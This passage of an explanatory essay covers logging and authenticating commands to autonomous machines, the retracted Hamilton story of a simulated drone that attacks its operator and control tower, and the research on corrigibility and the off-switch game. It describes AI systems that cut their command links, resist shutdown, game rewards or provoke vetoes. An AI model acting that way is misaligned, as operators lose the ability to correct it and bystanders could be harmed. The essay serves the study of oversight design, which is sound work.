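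Railways have an extra difficulty because trains cross company and national borders. A Czech locomotive in Poland must obey a Polish dispatcher's stop command at once. If commands are digitally signed, the locomotive needs only a list of the dispatchers' public keys to check them. The list isn't secret, but somebody has to keep it up to date in every cab.

### How outsiders can check the log

German law requires the keeper of a driverless car to store the commands sent to it. To check whether that record can be trusted, an outside auditor needs the operator's log, the machine's log and the hashes that the operator deposited earlier. If a recall order appears in the operator's log but not in the machine's, it probably never arrived. If an order appears only in the machine's log, the auditor should suspect a stolen key or a deleted entry. A drone that may be destroyed in use should send back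 the latest hash of its log whenever it has a link.

Auditors can check a random sample of the log instead of reading every entry. If someone has falsified 1% of the entries, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Operators can also arrange the hashes as a tree by repeatedly combining them in pairs until one remains. An operator can then prove that an order belongs to a log of a million entries by showing only that order and about 20 hashes, while keeping the other entries secret. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to expose falsely issued security certificates.

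This would suit an army that can't publish its orders. It could deposit each day's final hash with a court or a parliamentary committee and reveal individual entries years later, or only to an inspector with security clearance. Each entry should include a random number, because an outsider could otherwise guess a short order such as "return" and check the guess against its hash.

A hash cannot expose an order that the operator never logged. To guard against unlogged orders, the machine can refuse any grave order without a signed receipt from an independent log. But if the log's server fails or an enemy jams the connection to it, the machine may block a lawful order to fire when soldiers need it, so armies will resist the requirement. It would be easier to start with orders that can wait a few minutes, such as fleet-wide software updates, and the requirement should never apply to an order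 to stop.

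## The drone that attacks its own control tower: a thought experiment and its theory

In May 2023 an American colonel told a conference in London about a simulation in which a drone destroyed a communication tower so that its operator could no longer veto its attacks. He soon withdrew the claim, and the Air Force denied ever running such a simulation. But the story raises a possibility that jamming and outages don't, that a machine could gain by cutting its own command link. Researchers had already studied a simple version of this problem, and their answers depend on what the machine is rewarded for and how much it can learn from a veto.

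### What Colonel Hamilton said

At a Royal Aeronautical Society summit, Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described training a drone in simulation to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. He said the drone scored points for each site it destroyed, but its operator sometimes told it not to attack, so it killed the operator. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's orders. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023) quotes most of his account.

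The story spread widely after the Society published it. On 2 June the Society added a notice in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke", according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. He called the story a thought experiment from outside the military. Navy Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) reports that Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek denied the same day that the service had run any such simulation. Hamilton still thought the lesson was sound, and said nobody needed to run the experiment to see that this was a "plausible outcome".

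People understandably believed there had been a simulation, because his original words plainly described one. The denial is still more convincing than the story, because a drone could have learned this behaviour in a simulation only if programmers had let it destroy the operator and the tower and keep scoring afterwards. Paul Scharre, who helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, told DefenseScoop that learning software often finds loopholes in its reward, but rarely because it has understood its situation and turned on its controller. He gave the example of a program that learned to pause Tetris just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost.

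### Why a veto costs the drone points

Suppose the drone finds ten missile sites, each worth 10 points, and the operator vetoes three of the attacks. If the drone obeys, it scores 70. If it destroys the control tower first, then attacks all ten sites, it scores 100. Deducting 50 points for killing the operator doesn't change this, because the deduction doesn't apply to destroying the tower. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores more, which here means any behaviour that stops the veto from arriving, whether or not the drone resents the operator or fears being switched off.

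Destroying the tower helps the drone only if it may attack without a reply from its operator. In the original story, a person was supposed to give the final authorisation. If the drone had needed a "yes" for each attack, destroying the tower would have reduced its score to zero. Hamilton's drone must therefore have been allowed to attack when no reply came, though its designers could have chosen otherwise.

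Requiring permission doesn't remove the whole conflict, though. A drone that earns points only for destroying sites would still gain from every extra "yes". It might get more of them by sending the operator pictures in which the civilians near a site are hard to see. Authentication would stop the drone from forging a "yes", but only if the drone couldn't use the operator's key.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argue in *Corrigibility* (2015) that deducting points for each trick only gives the machine a reason to search for one that the rules don't cover. If the drone loses points for destroying the tower, it could fly behind a hill where the signal doesn't reach. They compare such penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, to counteract the heating coil. They would rather build a "corrigible" machine, which tolerates or helps with correction and doesn't deceive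 its programmers. It also repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and any new machine it creates must be corrigible too.

Another remedy is to reward the drone for obeying. If an obeyed veto earns 4 points and a destroyed site earns 10, the drone still gains 6 points whenever it avoids a veto. If an obeyed veto earns 12 points, the drone gains by provoking vetoes, perhaps by aiming at hospitals. It is indifferent only if an obeyed veto earns exactly 10 points. Soares and colleagues proved a general version of both failures for a machine with a shutdown button. The machine will give up some reward to keep people from pressing the button if the reward for shutting down is too low, or to get them to press it if that reward is too high.

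Setting the compensating reward correctly is difficult outside a toy example, because targets differ in value. An indifferent drone also has no reason to repair the tower after a storm. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their conditions. A later paper, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), claims to convert any goal into one that accepts shutdown, and proposes an extension for machines that build other machines.

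People disagree about how likely a real machine is to behave like Hamilton's. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a machine may have several goals, and that staying switched on might help with one but conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes. This is a fair objection to the claim that almost any capable machine would resist shutdown, but it doesn't apply to a drone whose only goal is a score for destroyed targets. Some current AI systems have avoided shutdown in tests, but Thorstad notes that clearer instructions often reduced or eliminated this and that the evidence is still limited. The reported autonomous attacks in Ukraine don't resolve the disagreement either, since people had apparently sent those drones out to attack without a link.

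### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) give their robot a different goal. It tries to do what is valuable to a person, but it isn't certain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off. Being off is worth 0 to both of them.

The basic game rests on strong assumptions. The robot and the person have the same goal, and the person knows whether the action is good and always chooses correctly. Asking has no downside, the answer always arrives, and they play only once.

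Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The robot knows these odds but not which case it is in. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If the robot waits, the person allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 6 on average (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0). The robot gains 4 by waiting, which is the average harm the veto prevents.

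Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that under these assumptions the robot never loses by waiting, and strictly gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even if it is 99% sure the action is good, waiting is worth 9.9 and acting is worth 9.8. Unlike Hamilton's drone, which treats a veto as an obstacle, this robot gains information it lacks from one.

The off switch is useful to the robot only because the person's decision depends on whether the action is good. If lightning switched the robot off at random 40% of the time, waiting would be worth 1.2 (0.6 × 2), less than acting at once. A failed radio link is more like the lightning than the person.

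### A link that sometimes fails

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't include an unreliable link, but it is easy to add one. Suppose the person's answer reaches the machine with probability q, and that failures have nothing to do with whether the action is good. When the link works, deferring to the person is worth 6, as before. When it fails, the value depends on the rule for silence:

stop on silence = 6 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 6q

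continue on silence = 6 × q + 2 × (1 − q) = 2 + 4q

Acting at once is still worth 2, so if the machine stops on silence, deferring is better only when q is greater than 1/3. If the machine continues on silence, deferring is never worse than acting at once, but the machine acts unsupervised every time the link fails.

| Link works | Stop on silence | Continue on silence | Chance of a harmful, unsupervised action if it continues |
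|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.8 | 32% |
| 50% | 3.0 | 4.0 | 20% |
| 90% | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4% |

This machine has no reason to attack its tower while it defers. If the link works 90% of the time and the machine continues when it receives no message, cutting the link would reduce the average value from 5.6 to 2, so the machine would do better to protect the tower. The same rule let Hamilton's drone gain by cutting its link, but it is harmless here because the two machines have different goals.

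Stop on silence is riskier in one respect. If jamming brings q below 1/3, the machine does better by not asking, so it would gain by bypassing the rule. An enemy who jams the link to stop a weapon could in theory give the weapon's software an incentive to ignore its operator. This is another reason to enforce the limit outside that software, for example with a lease that expires.

The table also makes continuing on silence look better than it usually is. Its average is higher in every row because the machine's own guess is worth 2, which is because the harm is no larger than the benefit. If the bad outcome counts as −100 instead of −10, acting at once is worth −34. With a link that works 90% of the time, stopping on silence is then still worth 5.4, but continuing is worth only 2. With a link that works 50% of the time, stopping is worth 3 and continuing −14. A weapon near civilians resembles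 this case of larger harm, and the choice between the two rules depends more on the size of the possible harm than on the quality of the radio.

The model also does not account for the fact that real link failures are often related to the danger, since an enemy jams where its most valuable targets are. In the worst case, the link fails exactly when the action is bad. In the original example, the link would then still work 60% of the time and the formula would give 4.4 for continuing on silence, but the true value would be 2 because no veto would arrive. Even with a perfect link, acting at once would be better if the delay reduced the value by more than 4, as it might for a gun defending a ship. The model also leaves out forged answers and links that return after a minute, and it counts bystanders only as far as the operator cares about them.

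### When the machine is certain, or the person is wrong

The robot defers because it is unsure what the person wants, so without that doubt it has no reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot that is certain will defer only if the person never makes a mistake. Suppose a drone's software is certain that a school bus is a rocket launcher and that destroying it is worth +10. The software would treat the operator's veto as a mistake and would score higher by preventing the veto.

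Programmers could cause this accidentally. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives scenarios in which programmers' errors in specifying the reward remove the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Soares and colleagues raised a similar objection before the game appeared. They imagine a machine with a mistaken goal, to maximise people's inner satisfaction, that is uncertain only about what satisfies them. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

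This seems to be the most serious objection to relying on the game. *Corrigibility Transformation* makes the same point more generally, since the result assumes a machine that already tries to serve a person's interests, and building one is a difficult open problem. Making Hamilton's drone uncertain about where the missile sites are would not make it obey vetoes.

People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. With the original numbers, if the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below 40%. If the machine is 90% sure that the action is good, e must be below 10%. In this example, the machine should defer only when the person is less likely to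 be wrong than the machine is.

An analyst who approves hundreds of targets in a shift might not meet that standard, and a machine built this way would have a reason to bypass the analyst. Real errors also follow more complicated patterns, because people are more careful with grave decisions and make more mistakes at night. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Wängberg and colleagues, extends the result to any pattern of human error and any belief the robot might hold, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

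Designers can't solve this by making the machine doubt everything, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too little confidence makes a machine ineffective, while too much makes it hard to correct. They also acknowledged that the person in their game is the only source of information about what is valuable. A machine with another source might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on what else the machine can find out, as well as on how accurately it judges its own uncertainty. Better cameras could therefore give a drone less reason to keep its command link.

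### When each side knows something different

An operator may know that a village is full of refugees while the drone's camera shows a launcher that the operator can't see. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study this kind of situation in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They find that a machine may do best by sometimes not asking the person, even if both have exactly the same goals and the person reasons perfectly.

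In their example, an assistant helps a person delete files. The person knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely. Running old code on the old system is worth +3, and running new code on the new system is worth +5. New code crashes the old system (−5), while old code fails harmlessly on the new one (−1). Doing nothing is worth 0 on either system.

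If the assistant always asks, the person has to decide without knowing which code it has. Her best choice is then to refuse if her computer has the old system and agree if it has the new one, which is worth +1 on average. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, she knows the code is new whenever it asks, and can refuse exactly when that code would crash her computer. This plan is worth +1.75 on average, even though the assistant acts without her approval half the time.

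Garber and colleagues prove that letting the assistant send her messages over a limited channel can make it ask less often. They construct cases in which one extra possible message changes the assistant's best policy from always asking to almost never asking. The extra message makes a better joint plan possible, and the assistant may act alone more often under that plan. If the assistant can send everything it knows, it can always defer without any loss. Reducing what the person can send to the assistant can also make it defer less.

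A jammed drone may have such a limited channel if, for instance, it can send a few status codes but no video. Adding a code for "target confirmed" won't necessarily make the drone consult its operator more.

In these examples the machine defers less but the result is no worse, because better communication never lowers the average value of the best plan. But Garber and colleagues warn that the score may not capture everything people want. A commander may insist on approving every attack for legal or moral reasons that the score leaves out. The results also assume that the person and the machine coordinate perfectly in a single round, and the researchers leave open how often such examples arise in practice. For grave actions it would be safer to always require approval than to let the machine calculate whether asking is worthwhile.
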